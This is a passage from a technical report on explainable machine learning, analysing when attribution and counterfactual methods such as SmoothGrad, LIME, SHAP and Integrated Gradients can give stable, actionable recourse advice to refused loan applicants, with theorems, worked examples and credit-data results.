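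Whether the two properties conflict depends on people's reach as well as on the model. In the valley with slopes from 6 to 7, z₁ = −1 and z₂ = 1, where people want approval at a threshold of zero, the model approves everyone at a distance of 6.5 or more from the centre. If people can move less than 6.5, those in the middle have no recourse, and the attribution may fade to zero there. If they can move 13 or more, every refused person can gain approval by moving right, so the method can send them all that way. The conflict exists only for reaches from 6.5 up to, but not including, 13. To establish whether a method could have both properties, a lender therefore needs to know its applicants' reach as well as its model.

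### Is one failure so bad?

A practical objection is that recourse sensitivity is too strict, because it requires success at every point where recourse exists. On the parabola, the method φ(x) = x is continuous and fails only at x = 0. If incomes or scores can take any value in a range, perhaps nobody's will be exactly zero.

This objection is right about the definition but underestimates the damage. A short calculation, which Fokkema and colleagues do not make, gives the width of the damaged region. Suppose that the attribution changes by at most K for each unit of x, and that people notice an attribution only if its size is at least m. Let c be a point where the attribution is zero. Then

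|φ(x)| = |φ(x) − φ(c)| ≤ K |x − c|,

so everyone closer to c than m/K gets an attribution smaller than m. These people occupy an interval of width 2m/K, and the true interval of weak advice may be wider, since K is only an upper limit on the rate of change.

On the parabola, a method's output could rise in a straight line from −1 at x = −0.75 to 1 at x = 0.75, so K is 4/3. If people ignore outputs between −0.1 and 0.1, the method fails everyone in an interval 0.15 wide, which is a tenth of the region where both directions work. That interval could contain nobody or half the applicants, depending on where they are.

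The designer can shrink the interval by making the attribution steeper. With K = 40, the interval could be as narrow as 0.005, but two people 0.05 apart might then get attributions of −1 and 1. An attribution such as the cube root of x is continuous but infinitely steep at zero, so it has no finite K and the calculation doesn't apply to it. Its advice is weak only very close to zero, but it changes extremely rapidly there.

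One could instead require that everyone with recourse get an attribution of size at least m. The method must then jump from −m or lower to m or higher, a difference of at least 2m. Without such a minimum, the jump can be tiny. For example, the method that gives 0.001 at zero and x everywhere else is recourse sensitive on the parabola and jumps by only 0.001. *Mathematical foundations of explainable AI and advances in bandit optimisation* (2026), a doctoral thesis that includes the result, says that very similar users may get "drastically different explanations". That stronger conclusion requires either a minimum size or a reader who looks only at the attribution's direction.

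Many people will look only at the direction of an attribution. The attribution can pass continuously through zero at c, from a very small negative number just to the left to a very small positive one just to the right. A lender who turned these two numbers into advice would tell one person to lower x and the other to raise it. The advice is just as contradictory when the numbers are small.

### One vector, read as a direction

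A person in the middle of the valley has two good options, −1 and 1, but the method can return only one. Averaging them doesn't help, because the average is zero, which recommends no change. Van Erven lists sets of explanations and randomised explanations among the possible ways around Theorem 4. The theorem covers neither, because it assumes that each person gets a single vector and that the same input always gives the same vector.

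It also matters that people read the vector as a direction to move in. The 2026 thesis points out that "importance" is often ambiguous in attribution methods, and offers the direction as one interpretation. A lender might send applicants the slope of the score only to describe how the model behaves near them. At the bottom of the parabola, the slope is zero, which is a correct description because a very small change in x barely changes the score there. The applicant is mistaken only if she concludes that she can't improve her score, since a move of 1 in either direction would raise it as much as she wants.

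## Which models allow both properties

Theorem 4 leaves open which models avoid the conflict. Fokkema and colleagues also looked for models for which the closest counterfactual is a stable explanation. They determined exactly which models allow both properties when people can change only one feature.

### Convex approval regions

Suppose people want approval and only their reach limits them. Let U be the set of inputs that the model approves, meaning those with f(y) ≥ 0. This set is convex if the straight line between any two approved inputs passes only through approved inputs. According to Theorem 6 of Fokkema and colleagues, if f is continuous and U is convex, then the vector from x to the nearest approved input,

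φ(x) = P(x) − x,

is both recourse sensitive and continuous, whatever the reach. The map P is the nearest-point projection onto U.

We already know that the closest counterfactual is recourse sensitive, so the proof has to show that it is unique and moves continuously with x. Because f is continuous, U is closed, meaning that it includes its edge. In a space with finitely many features, every non-empty closed set has a point nearest to x, as Gutev (2026) notes in *Kirszbraun's Intersection Property and Nonexpansive Extensions*. This point is unique because U is convex. If two approved inputs tied for closest to x, the model would also approve the point halfway between them, which is closer.

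The continuity of P is a standard fact of geometry. Take a refused input x. Seen from P(x), the directions to x and to any other approved point z are at least 90 degrees apart, since otherwise a small step from P(x) towards z would lead closer to x. One can write this as an inequality for x with z = P(x′), and again for a second input x′ with z = P(x). Adding the two inequalities and rearranging gives

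‖P(x) − P(x′)‖² + ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖² ≤ ‖x − x′‖².

The explanation therefore never changes by more than the input does, so it is Lipschitz continuous with L = 1. This is stronger than the property stated in Theorem 6.

Linear classifiers are the main models that allow both properties, because they approve everything on one side of a straight boundary. The first loan applicant's vector is (1, −2), as before. The second applicant, who earns £100 more, gets a similar vector, (0.98, −1.96), so she should earn £980 more and owe £1,960 less. Logistic regression, which turns a linear score into a probability, also allows both properties because it has the same kind of boundary.

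Some nonlinear models also meet the condition. If a lender approves only people who pass all of several cut-offs, the approved region is an intersection of convex sets, which is always convex. The region is generally not convex if the lender instead approves anyone who passes at least one cut-off. More generally, U is convex whenever the score is concave, meaning that its graph never dips below the straight line between any two of its points. Fokkema and colleagues call their requirements very restrictive, since only very simple classifiers are concave.

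### Why the closest counterfactual needs convexity

If x has two nearest approved points, p and q, a tiny step from x towards either one makes it the only nearest point, so the explanation jumps at x. The closest-counterfactual method therefore avoids jumps only if every input has a unique nearest approved point.

Bunt and Motzkin showed independently in the mid-1930s that a closed set in Euclidean space, where distance is measured in a straight line, must be convex if every point in the space has exactly one nearest point in the set. *Chebyshev Sets, Klee Sets, and Chebyshev Centers with respect to Bregman Distances* (2010) restates this result. Together with Theorem 6, it implies that if any combination of feature values is possible, the closest-counterfactual vector is continuous everywhere exactly when the approved region is convex.

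Fokkema and colleagues state that, in every convex domain, the approved region is convex exactly when each refused person has a unique nearest approved point. This is slightly too general. Suppose the second of two features can't be negative, and a model refuses everyone less than 2 away from the point (0, −1). The approved region isn't convex, because the model approves (−2, 0) and (2, 0) but refuses (0, 0), which lies halfway between them. Yet every refused person has a unique nearest approved point, directly away from (0, −1). The only tie would be at (0, −1) itself, which is outside the domain because its second feature is negative.

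### Options that differ from person to person

Theorem 6 assumes that everyone is aiming for the same approved region, U. But a person who wants to double her score has a target that depends on her current score, and her constraints may depend on her circumstances. Theorem 7 therefore replaces U with a set U(x), which contains the inputs that would satisfy a person at x and that her constraints permit, whether or not she can reach them.

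The theorem requires each U(x) to be closed and the sets to vary hemi-continuously with x. First, hemi-continuity requires each of a person's options to have a close equivalent among the options of people sufficiently similar to her, so options can't suddenly vanish. Second, any open region that contains all her options must also contain all the options of people sufficiently similar to her, so new options can't suddenly appear far away. A training grant for people who earn at most £20,000 could break the first requirement, since someone who earns a pound more would have none of the options that depend on the grant.

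Under these conditions, pointing to the nearest member of U(x) is recourse sensitive. It is also continuous when restricted to people whose nearest member is unique.

Fokkema and colleagues apply this to the score f(x) = exp(b‖x‖), where b is positive and ‖x‖ is the distance from the origin. Everyone wants to double the score. This requires b‖y‖ to be at least b‖x‖ + ln 2, so

U(x) = { y : ‖y‖ ≥ ‖x‖ + (ln 2)/b }.

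The nearest such point lies straight outward, and everyone has to move the same distance, (ln 2)/b, which is about 6.9 if b is 0.1. The sets U(x) aren't convex, since each is the outside of a ball. But only a person at the origin would have more than one nearest point, and the example removes the origin from the domain.

This satisfies the definition of continuity without giving much stability. Two people at 0.01 and −0.01 on the same axis are 0.02 apart, but their vectors have length 6.9 and point in opposite directions. The method avoids a jump only because the origin, where the jump would be, is not a possible input. With two or more features, an input can also move around the origin, and its vector turns gradually as it does. The method isn't Lipschitz continuous, because the vector turns faster and faster on smaller circles around the origin.

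The paper also gives a simpler set of conditions: the domain is closed and bounded, and the utility is continuous and concave in y for each x. These don't quite guarantee hemi-continuity, which fails, for example, when a single feature runs from 0 to 1 and the utility is x(y − 1) with a threshold of zero. A person at 0 meets the threshold at every y, but everyone else meets it only at y = 1. The nearest-option method therefore recommends a change of 0 to the person at 0 and a change of almost 1 to the person next to her. On a convex domain without other constraints, the conditions are enough if everyone also has some option with utility above the threshold.

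### An exact answer for one feature

Theorems 6 and 7 give sufficient conditions, so a model that doesn't meet them may still allow both properties. For a single feature, Fokkema and colleagues settled the question in Theorem 10, which covers any model, utility, reach and constraints. L and R are again the sets of people who can succeed by moving left or right, and O is the set of people who are satisfied where they are.

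A continuous, recourse sensitive method exists exactly when one can divide all these people into a "left" group chosen from L, a "right" group chosen from R and a "stay" group chosen from O so that two conditions hold. First, the left and right groups must be separated, meaning neither overlaps the closure of the other. A set's closure is the set together with every point its members come arbitrarily close to. Second, the closure of the stay group must not contain anyone from the other two groups.

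Two sets are separated if they have no member in common and neither contains a point that the other comes arbitrarily close to. The numbers below 1 and the numbers above 1 are separated, because 1 belongs to neither set. If we add 1 to the upper set, the sets are still disjoint but no longer separated, because the lower numbers come arbitrarily close to 1. When the left and right groups are separated on an unbroken line, someone between a person in the left group and a person in the right group must belong to neither, and the attribution can pass through zero at that person.

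The proof works in both directions. Given a continuous, recourse sensitive method, sorting people by whether their attribution is negative, positive or zero produces groups that meet the two conditions, because the method is continuous. Conversely, given suitable groups, two open sets that don't overlap can enclose the left and right groups without including anyone from the stay group. The attribution is −d/(1 + d) in the set around the left group, d/(1 + d) in the set around the right group, and zero everywhere else, where d is the distance to the nearest point outside the set in question. This attribution is continuous because d shrinks to zero at the edge of each set. Its sign is right for everyone in the two groups, but its size doesn't measure how far they need to move.

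### A refused band

Consider a model that refuses everyone in a band of width w and approves everyone on either side, including both edges. Theorem 10 gives a different answer for three ranges of the reach δ:

- If δ is less than w/2, both properties are possible. People in the middle can't get out on either side, so the left and right groups have a gap between them.
- If δ is at least w/2 but less than w, no method has both properties. Everyone in the band can get out, so there is no gap, and one group would have to include the whole band. But people close to the left edge can't reach the right edge, and people close to the right edge can't reach the left one.
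- If δ is at least w, both properties are possible again. Everyone in the band can get out on the right, so they can all belong to the right group.

The lender who refuses loans between £10,000 and £20,000 has a band £10,000 wide, so the conflict exists when the reach is at least £5,000 but less than £10,000. The valley in the proof of Theorem 4 follows the same pattern, with limits of 6.5 and 13.

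This approved region isn't convex, and the closest counterfactual jumps at £15,000 however far people can move. Other methods can still have both properties when the reach is short or long. With a reach of £4,000, applicants who ask for between £14,000 and £16,000 have no recourse, so the lender can let the attribution fade to zero there. With a reach of £10,000, the lender can use the attribution (a − 10)(20 − a) for refused applicants, where the applicant asks for £1,000 × a. This is positive throughout the refused band and zero at both edges. Approved applicants get an attribution of zero.

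Neither solution is attractive. The method for the short reach works only if there is a group of people whom no explanation can help. If they could change their requests by £5,000, they would all have recourse, but no method could then be both recourse sensitive and continuous. Under the method for the long reach, someone who asks for £10,100 is advised to ask for £9,900 more, although she could get a loan by asking for £100 less. If the letters also stated amounts, hers would state £9,900 while an applicant for £10,000 would need no change, so the jump would return at the edge of the band. The attribution avoids this jump only because recourse sensitivity ignores the length of the vector.

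Letting people move further doesn't always remove the conflict. On the parabola f(x) = x², where people want to gain 1 point, both properties are possible if people can move less than 1, because those around zero have no recourse. The conflict persists for every distance from 1 upwards, because people far enough from zero can succeed in only one direction.

Theorem 11 makes the grouping easier to check when nobody is satisfied in advance, for example when everyone wants to gain a point. The first step is to divide L and R into unbroken intervals. An interval can't be split between the two groups, because the pieces would touch. If an interval of L lies inside a larger interval of R, everyone in it has to join the right group. If an interval of R lies inside a larger interval of L, everyone in it has to join the left group. The designer has a choice only where an interval of L is exactly the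 same as an interval of R.

For f(x) = cos x, whether a method can have both properties depends on the reach. Suppose again that everyone wants to gain 1 point. With a reach of 2π, everyone whose score is zero or less can reach a peak on either side, and nobody else has recourse. Each trough is then an interval of both L and R, so the designer can choose left or right for each trough separately. With a reach of π, the trough between π/2 and 3π/2 has recourse to the left up to 4π/3 and recourse to the right from 2π/3. These intervals overlap without either containing the other, so no method can have both properties.

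### A refused disc

With two features, a vector can turn, so the argument for the band no longer applies directly. In an appendix, Fokkema and colleagues study a model with the score f(x) = ‖x‖² − 1, which refuses everyone inside a circle of radius 1 and approves everyone else. They also count a move from approval to refusal as a success, and they leave out a reach of exactly 2. For people who only want approval and can change both features freely, the limits are the same as for a band of width 2.

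If the reach is less than 1, a person at the centre has no recourse, so their vector can be zero. The method can give refused people the vector (1 − ‖x‖²)x, which is zero at the centre and points outward elsewhere in the disc, and give approved people zero. If the reach is 2 or more, any refused person can leave the disc by moving in any direction. The vector (1 − ‖x‖², 0) then works for all of them, since it always points right and shrinks to zero at the edge.

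No method has both properties when the reach δ is at least 1 but less than 2. Everyone in the disc can reach the edge by moving straight outward, so nobody's vector can be zero. A person at distance r from the centre who moves straight inward must travel 1 + r to reach the opposite edge. If r is greater than δ − 1, this is beyond her reach, so her vector can't point straight inward.

Suppose the attribution is drawn as an arrow at each point of a circle around the centre, with a radius between δ − 1 and 1. No arrow on this circle is zero or points straight inward, so each can swing gradually through less than half a turn until it points straight outward. Outward arrows make exactly one full turn over one trip round the circle. The number of turns is a whole number, so it can't change while the arrows swing gradually, and the original arrows must also make one full turn.

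If no arrow inside the circle is zero, the number of turns stays at one as the circle shrinks towards its centre. But very close to the centre, continuity makes all the arrows nearly equal to the one at the centre, so they make no full turn. Some arrow inside the circle must therefore be zero, and the person at that point has recourse.

This is an instance of the Poincaré–Bohl theorem. *Generalizing the Poincaré–Miranda theorem* (Fonda and Gidoni, 2015) gives a short proof. Suppose a continuous map assigns a vector to each point of a bounded region around the origin. If no vector on the region's boundary points directly away from the origin, the vector is zero somewhere in the region or on its boundary. Here the theorem applies to −φ. The appendix uses the whole refused disc as the region, but the people on its edge already have approval, so their vectors could point inward without breaking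 any rule. Using the smaller circle avoids this problem. The theorem holds for any number of features, and with one feature it reduces to the intermediate value theorem.

The same argument shows that the exponential example depends on leaving out the origin. With the origin included, no method has both properties for any reach of (ln 2)/b or more. Everyone can double the score within that reach by moving outward, but people far enough from the origin can't do so by moving inward through the centre.

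### Changing one feature at a time

Theorem 12 extends the exact answer to any number of features if each person can change only one of them. With d features there are 2d instructions, such as "raise income" or "reduce debt". The theorem requires a group for each instruction and a group of satisfied people who change nothing. The instruction groups must be separated from one another, and the closure of the satisfied group must not intersect any of them.

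When people can change only one feature, a vector can't turn gradually from "raise income" to "reduce debt", because the diagonal directions in between require changing both. So if the refused people who have recourse form a connected region, meaning one that can't be split into two non-empty separated sets, a single instruction has to work for all of them.

Limiting people to changing one feature at a time makes the conflict worse on the refused disc. However short the reach, everyone in a sufficiently thin ring just inside the edge can get out by changing one feature. Because the ring is connected, a stable explanation must give everyone in it the same instruction, but no instruction works for all of them. "Raise the first feature" fails on the far left of the ring unless the reach is at least 2, and the other three instructions fail at corresponding places. The two properties are therefore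 incompatible for every reach below 2. People who can change both features have no such conflict when their reach is below 1, because the direction of the recommended change can turn gradually around the ring. The appendix claims that the single-feature conflict exists at every reach, but that depends on counting moves into the disc as successes.

Some people can change their prediction only by changing two or more features together, and Theorem 12 treats them as having no recourse. Cheon and colleagues developed scores that measure how responsive a prediction is to changes in each feature. They point out that if all of a person's scores are zero, either her prediction is fixed or she can change it only by changing several features together.

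Nobody seems to have worked out exactly which models allow both properties when people can change several features freely. Fokkema and colleagues leave the problem open, noting that an attribution can then point in infinitely many directions and that a general utility function puts very little structure on the set of directions that provide recourse. They suggest that progress may require focusing on particular utility functions.

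### Rare ties can affect many people

The closest counterfactual jumps only at ties, which are rare in a precise sense. Erdös (1945) proved in *Some Remarks on the Measurability of Certain Sets* that, for any closed set, the points with more than one nearest member have measure zero. This means they have no area in two dimensions and no volume in three. If applicants' features follow a probability distribution with a density, the chance that a given applicant is exactly at a tie is zero.

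His proof first considers ties in which the nearest points are at least a fixed distance c apart. Close to any such tie, a narrow cone from the tie towards one of its nearest points contains no other tie of this kind. Every small ball around the tie therefore has a cone-shaped part that is empty of these ties. A set with positive measure would fill almost all of the small balls around most of its points, so these ties have measure zero. Repeating the argument for smaller and smaller values of c covers all ties.

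But a set without area can still run through the middle of a population. Erdös proved in 1946 that all the ties lie on countably many surfaces, each one dimension lower than the space (Hajłasz, 2020, *On an old theorem of Erdös about ambiguous locus*). With two features, these surfaces are curves, and people on opposite sides of a curve can get very different advice. Everyone close enough to a jump has a near neighbour with a very different explanation, so Fokkema and colleagues reject the inference that few ties mean few affected people.

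Suppose a model refuses everyone between −1 and 1, and the applicants in this band are evenly spread. The two ends of the band are equally close only at zero, so the advice changes direction there. If a recorded value can be wrong by up to 0.05 in either direction, the advice could be reversed for everyone between −0.05 and 0.05, who make up 5% of the refused applicants. If errors of every size up to 0.05 are equally likely, the advice would be reversed for a quarter of this group, or 1.25% of all refused applicants.

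With errors of up to e and a refused band of width w, the proportion of refused applicants at risk is 2e/w, as long as this is no more than 1. If the model instead had many refused bands, half of the refused applicants would be at risk with bands 0.2 wide, and all of them with bands 0.1 wide, even though the ties would still have measure zero.

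## How SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP fail to give recourse

Theorem 4 implies that an explanation method that is always stable must fail to give recourse on some models. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* proves that SmoothGrad and C-LIME are stable if the model's gradient never exceeds some fixed length. The valley in the proof of Theorem 4 meets this condition, so both methods are continuous on the valley and neither can be recourse sensitive there.

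### SmoothGrad and C-LIME

C-LIME is simpler than ordinary LIME, because it gives all the random copies of x equal weight and always keeps every feature. If SmoothGrad and C-LIME draw their copies from the same normal distribution, they give the same explanation on average. With noise of standard deviation σ, both assign feature i the weight

cov(aᵢ, f(a)) / σ²,

where a is a random copy of x and the covariance measures how far the feature and the score rise and fall together.

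The paper gives G/2σ as the Lipschitz constant for both methods, where G is the maximum length of the gradient, but this is slightly too small. For f(x) = |x|, G is 1, but the SmoothGrad attribution has a slope of about 0.8/σ at zero, and rounding off the corner of the graph hardly changes this. A constant of G/σ is always large enough. The error doesn't affect Theorem 4, which needs only continuity.

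Fokkema and colleagues show how SmoothGrad fails when people want to raise their score f(x) = x². The gradient is 2x, and SmoothGrad averages it over inputs with zero-mean noise added, which still gives 2x however large the noise is. C-LIME also gives 2x. Both attributions are therefore zero at x = 0, although a person there can gain a point by moving 1 in either direction.

In practice, SmoothGrad uses a finite number of copies, so on the parabola it returns 2x plus twice the average noise. With σ = 1 and 100 copies, the average noise is typically about 0.1, so a person at zero gets a small positive or negative number. Either sign is good advice for her, but a second run may reverse it. Reusing the same noise for everybody would prevent the reversal, but the method would then return zero for someone slightly to one side of the centre.

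The failure is more widespread on the valley. In the version where people have a reach of 8, the floor runs from −6 to 6 and each slope is 1 wide. The gradient on the floor is zero, so only copies that land on a slope contribute to the average. A person at 3 can get out only on the right, and with σ = 1 each of her copies has a 0.13% chance of landing on the right-hand slope. With 100 copies, there is an 88% chance that none does and that her attribution is exactly zero. C-LIME has almost the same problem, since a line fitted to 100 equal scores is flat. More noise would help her, but the person at the centre would still get zero on average, because the gradients of the two slopes cancel out.

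The experiments in the paper used small neural networks and three datasets: one simulated, one on company bankruptcies and one on online shopping. SmoothGrad and C-LIME agreed closely with as few as 100 copies, and about 200 were enough to make SmoothGrad's explanations nearly the same for neighbouring inputs. These results concern only stability, and an attribution of zero for everyone on the valley floor would also be perfectly stable while giving them no recourse.

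Theorem 4 implies only that ordinary LIME must lack at least one of the two properties on some models, because it may not be continuous. By default, LIME's software sorts each feature's values into intervals, so an explanation can change abruptly when a person's value moves from one interval to the next.

### Integrated Gradients and SHAP

Integrated Gradients is continuous too, and it can give bad advice to far more people. Fokkema and colleagues use the score f(x) = exp(−x²), a bell-shaped curve with its peak at zero, and suppose that people want to reduce it by some factor. It could be an estimated risk of default, for example. With one feature and a baseline of zero, the attribution is

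φ(x) = f(x) − f(0) = exp(−x²) − 1.

This is zero at the peak and negative everywhere else, so everyone except the person at zero would read it as advice to move left.

The paper leaves the factor and the reach open. The following numbers are not in it, but they follow from its example if people want to halve their score and can change x by at most 1. Moving from x to y divides the score by exp(y² − x²), so the move succeeds if y² − x² is at least ln 2, or about 0.693. Moving left by the full 1 gives

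(x − 1)² − x² = 1 − 2x,

which is at least 0.693 only when x is about 0.153 or less. A shorter move to the left can't succeed where the full one fails. By symmetry, moving right works for everyone at −0.153 or above, so everyone has recourse. Yet the attribution fails the person at zero and everyone above 0.153.

A person at x = 1 has a score of 0.37 and an attribution of −0.63. If she follows it and moves left by 1, she reaches the peak and her score rises to 1. She could have halved her score by moving right by 0.31.

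Reversing the sign of the attribution only moves the failure to the other side of −0.153. If a negative weight is taken to mean that the feature lowers the score, someone who wants a low score should move against the attribution. Everyone except the person at zero would then move right, which works for people above −0.153 but fails everyone below it.

Choosing another baseline doesn't help either. The curve is symmetric, so two people equally far from the peak on opposite sides have the same score and get the same attribution, f(x) minus the baseline's score. But they need opposite advice if they are more than 0.153 from the peak. This happens because Integrated Gradients multiplies the average gradient by x minus the baseline. With a baseline of zero, the average gradient alone has opposite signs on the two sides of the peak, and moving against it works for everyone except the person at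 zero. Multiplying it by x, which also changes sign at the peak, removes that difference in sign.

SHAP has this weakness too. With a single feature, the SHAP value is the score minus the average score. On the parabola, if the average score is 1, people at −3 and 3 both get an attribution of 8. If both take the positive number as a reason to move right, the person at 3 will raise her score, but the person at −3 will lower hers from 9 to 1 by moving 2 units.

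### The profile pictures

Fokkema and colleagues also compared the methods on images. Their example comes from van Erven's attempts to get a new Dutch railways card, when he couldn't work out why the system had rejected his photograph.

They made 53 grey-scale pictures from a single icon of a person, varying the contrast between person and background, and labelled each picture by hand as accepted or rejected. Their model subtracts the average brightness of the background from that of the person and squares the difference. It accepts the picture if the result is at least 5961.34, which means the two averages must differ by at least about 77 brightness levels. With this threshold, the model reproduced all their labels.

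The researchers calculated plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients from formulas, and used the standard software for LIME and SHAP. LIME explains images using superpixels, which are groups of pixels treated as one feature. In a manual version, the researchers supplied two superpixels, the person and the background, while in an automatic version LIME's default algorithm divided up the picture.

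For one rejected picture, the gradient methods and automatic LIME gave useful maps, which suggested darkening the background relative to the person, but manual LIME and SHAP did not. For another rejected picture, each method gave every pixel the same value, which was zero for the gradient methods and automatic LIME, large and positive for manual LIME, and tiny and negative for SHAP. Changing all pixels equally doesn't change the contrast, so none of these maps could help, even though a user able to change the picture enough could have got it accepted by darkening the background.

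This is the parabola again, with the difference in brightness in place of x. The gradient is proportional to that difference, so the maps of zeros mean that the person and the background were equally bright on average. The user could succeed by making the person lighter or darker than the background, but the slope is zero at the current picture, which lies between these two options. The printed formula for Integrated Gradients leaves out the multiplication by each pixel's brightness. Including it would change some other pictures' maps but not this one's, because the gradient is zero all the way from the black baseline to the picture.

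The experiment illustrates the failure without measuring how common it is. The researchers designed both the pictures and the model, and they don't report how many of the 53 pictures got maps that failed.

### The reasons that lenders list

Cheon and colleagues measured how often explanations fail on credit data. They define the responsiveness score of feature j as

μⱼ(x) = Pr( f(x + a) = approval | a ∈ Aⱼ(x) ),

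where Aⱼ(x) contains every permitted change to that feature, along with its effects on other features. For instance, an applicant can't add years to her account history without getting older. If all permitted changes are equally likely, the score is the proportion of them that lead to approval.

In their invented example, a lender refuses a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor. The model would approve her with two loans or none, but not with one. Her number of loans therefore has a responsiveness score of 2/3. Finding a guarantor would be enough on its own, so that feature scores 1, and age scores 0 because she can't change it.

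The researchers used three public datasets: HELOC, with 5,842 applicants for home equity loans; German Credit, with 1,000 applicants; and Give Me Some Credit, with 120,268 borrowers. On each dataset, they trained a logistic regression and two models that combine many decision trees, a random forest and XGBoost. They divided continuous features into a few levels so that they could check every permitted change. They ruled out only plainly impossible changes, such as altering one's age or erasing a past late payment. For every refused applicant, they listed the four features with the largest LIME or SHAP scores, because the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau recommends giving four reasons in adverse action notices.

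The table's second column gives the percentage of refused applicants who could get approval by changing a single feature. The next two columns give the percentage of all refused applicants whose list contained no such feature. The last two, calculated from the published figures, limit this percentage to applicants for whom a single change could work.

| Dataset and model | One change can work | No useful feature, LIME | No useful feature, SHAP | Missed by LIME | Missed by SHAP |
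|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC, logistic regression | 41.0 | 92.7 | 77.3 | 82 | 45 |
| HELOC, random forest | 31.7 | 86.5 | 78.2 | 57 | 31 |
| HELOC, XGBoost | 25.3 | 93.2 | 82.3 | 73 | 30 |
| German Credit, logistic regression | 74.2 | 91.7 | 100.0 | 89 | 100 |
| German Credit, random forest | 48.0 | 100.0 | 89.1 | 100 | 77 |
| German Credit, XGBoost | 68.2 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 100 | 99 |
| Give Me Some Credit, logistic regression | 72.4 | 65.5 | 46.8 | 52 | 27 |
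| Give Me Some Credit, random forest | 93.2 | 56.5 | 26.8 | 53 | 21 |
| Give Me Some Credit, XGBoost | 76.0 | 41.8 | 43.3 | 23 | 25 |

The middle columns overstate how badly the methods do. With logistic regression on HELOC, 36.8% of refused applicants had to change at least two features to get approval, and 22.2% couldn't get it by any permitted change. No list of single features to change could have helped either group. But the last two columns show that LIME and SHAP also missed many people whom a better list would have helped, including almost everyone in some of the German Credit results.

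Cheon and colleagues report that, for one refused borrower in the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the top four SHAP features were her history of late payment, her credit utilisation (the share of her available credit in use), her age and her number of dependents. She couldn't change three of these, and no change to her credit utilisation would have led to approval. She could have been approved by raising her income or by having more than one credit line, but neither feature was in the top four.

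Dropping the features that nobody can change and listing the top four of the rest helped only partly. With logistic regression on HELOC, the share of SHAP lists with at least one useful feature rose from 22.7% to 29.7%. On German Credit, where only 9 of the 36 features can change, it rose from 0% to 34.9%.

Theorem 4 can't explain these failures, because the researchers divided the features into levels. This made the possible applicants isolated points, where every method counts as continuous. LIME and SHAP failed because they don't take into account which changes lead to approval.

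### Amounts and directions

Cheon and colleagues then left the continuous features of Give Me Some Credit unchanged and trained another XGBoost model, which refused 23,459 people. For each feature that a person could change, the researchers sampled 500 permitted changes. Credit utilisation appeared in 32.3% of the SHAP lists, but changing it could lead to approval in only 10.7% of those cases. For monthly income, the figures were 48.1% and 20.6%.

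Even a feature that could lead to approval could mislead the applicant. One applicant was using 99% of her available credit. The model would approve her if she cut this to 66%, but not if she cut it to 55%. Another had a monthly income of 4,100, and the only change to it that would lead to approval was a reduction of at least 581. Fewer than 7% of the lists contained even one feature that could lead to approval, kept working beyond some threshold, and worked in the direction people would expect. No list consisted entirely of such features.

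The first applicant's case also shows that a model trained on real credit data can have the structure that causes the conflict in the impossibility theorem. The model would approve her at a utilisation below about 50.4% or between 65.1% and 67.7%, but refuse her between 50.4% and 65.1%. Suppose that people in this refused band who otherwise resemble her can change only their utilisation. If their reach is between roughly 7 and 15 percentage points, then by the earlier analysis of refused bands, no method can be both recourse sensitive and continuous. The study doesn't report how many people are in such bands.

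The study's design probably makes the lists look more useful than they are, because it allows changes of any size within each feature's own limits. For example, anyone can in principle raise their monthly income above 10,000. Real applicants face more constraints, as the researchers acknowledge, so fewer of the listed features would help them. But the design is also too harsh, because it counts a list as useless if no feature on it works alone, even if changing two together would be enough. The responsiveness score also treats all permitted changes as equally likely, whereas people choose what to change. The lists contain no signs or amounts, so the study tests the letters that lenders send rather than the attribution vectors behind them.

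### Describing a prediction or giving advice

A defender of these methods can reply that their inventors designed them to describe predictions, not to advise people. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) states that the goal of attribution is to score each feature's contribution to the difference between f(x) and the score at the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues require these contributions to add up to the difference, an axiom they call completeness. Integrated Gradients is correct by that standard on the bell curve, because the person at x = 1 scores 0.63 less than the baseline and her attribution is −0.63.

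This is a fair defence of the methods as descriptions of a score, but they can still mislead readers about a decision. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) gives examples in which one feature has a large Shapley weight although changing it may not affect the decision, and another has a weight of zero although changing it alone would reverse the decision. The weight can be zero because Shapley values average a feature's effect over the different orders in which the features can be revealed. If the feature moves the decision towards approval in some orders and away from it in others, the effects can cancel out.

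*Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) takes the defence further. Besides pointing out that the law doesn't require lenders to offer recourse, it argues that applicants generally can't change their credit history or job status, so there may be none to offer. The claim about applicants is too sweeping for the data Cheon and colleagues studied, where between 0.2% and 53.1% of refused applicants had no recourse, depending on the dataset and model. The true figures are probably higher, since the constraints were so lenient, but many more applicants would have to lack recourse for it to be as rare as the paper suggests.

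The defence also depends on how people read the explanation. An applicant who sees "income" at the top of a list of reasons may well conclude that she should earn more, even if the lender only meant to describe the model. A lender that sends SHAP or LIME scores should therefore say that they are not advice, and work out separately what the applicant could change.

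## Why similar people can get very different counterfactual explanations

A lender that wants to advise applicants, not just describe their scores, can send each applicant her closest counterfactual. This gives everyone who has recourse a direction that works. For models covered by the impossibility theorem, the advice must therefore change abruptly between people who are almost alike, and this can happen even when the approval rule is very simple.

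### An income-or-savings rule

In an example invented for this report, a lender approves anyone whose income or savings reach £50,000. One applicant earns £40,000 and has saved £39,900, while another earns £39,900 and has saved £40,000. In thousands of pounds, they are at (40, 39.9) and (39.9, 40), which are about 0.14 apart.

The first applicant is 10 short on income and 10.1 short on savings. Her closest counterfactual is (50, 39.9), so the lender advises her to earn £10,000 more and leave her savings alone. The second applicant is closer to the threshold on savings, so the lender advises him to save £10,000 more and leave his income alone. The two vectors, (10, 0) and (0, 10), are 14.1 apart, a hundred times the distance between the applicants. If the applicants were ten times closer together, at (40, 39.99) and (39.99, 40), the vectors would still be 14.1 apart.

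Under the income-or-savings rule, the jump occurs along a whole line of refused applicants, those whose income and savings are equal and both below 50. Each of them has more than one closest change that would reverse the refusal. On the refused disc, only the person at the centre does.

The two applicants at least have equally far to go. The distance to the closest approved point can't differ between two people by more than the distance between them, because each could aim for the other's target. *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* (Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues, 2021) describes a more unequal case, in which one of two financially similar applicants needs only a little more monthly income and the other needs a lot more, along with other changes. This can't happen if the lender finds the closest counterfactual for both and measures distance in the same way, but it can if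 the search stops at a counterfactual that isn't the closest, or if the distance is a poor measure of effort. Slack and colleagues (2021) showed that a developer can build a model that exploits the instability of counterfactual explanations.

### Recommending both changes

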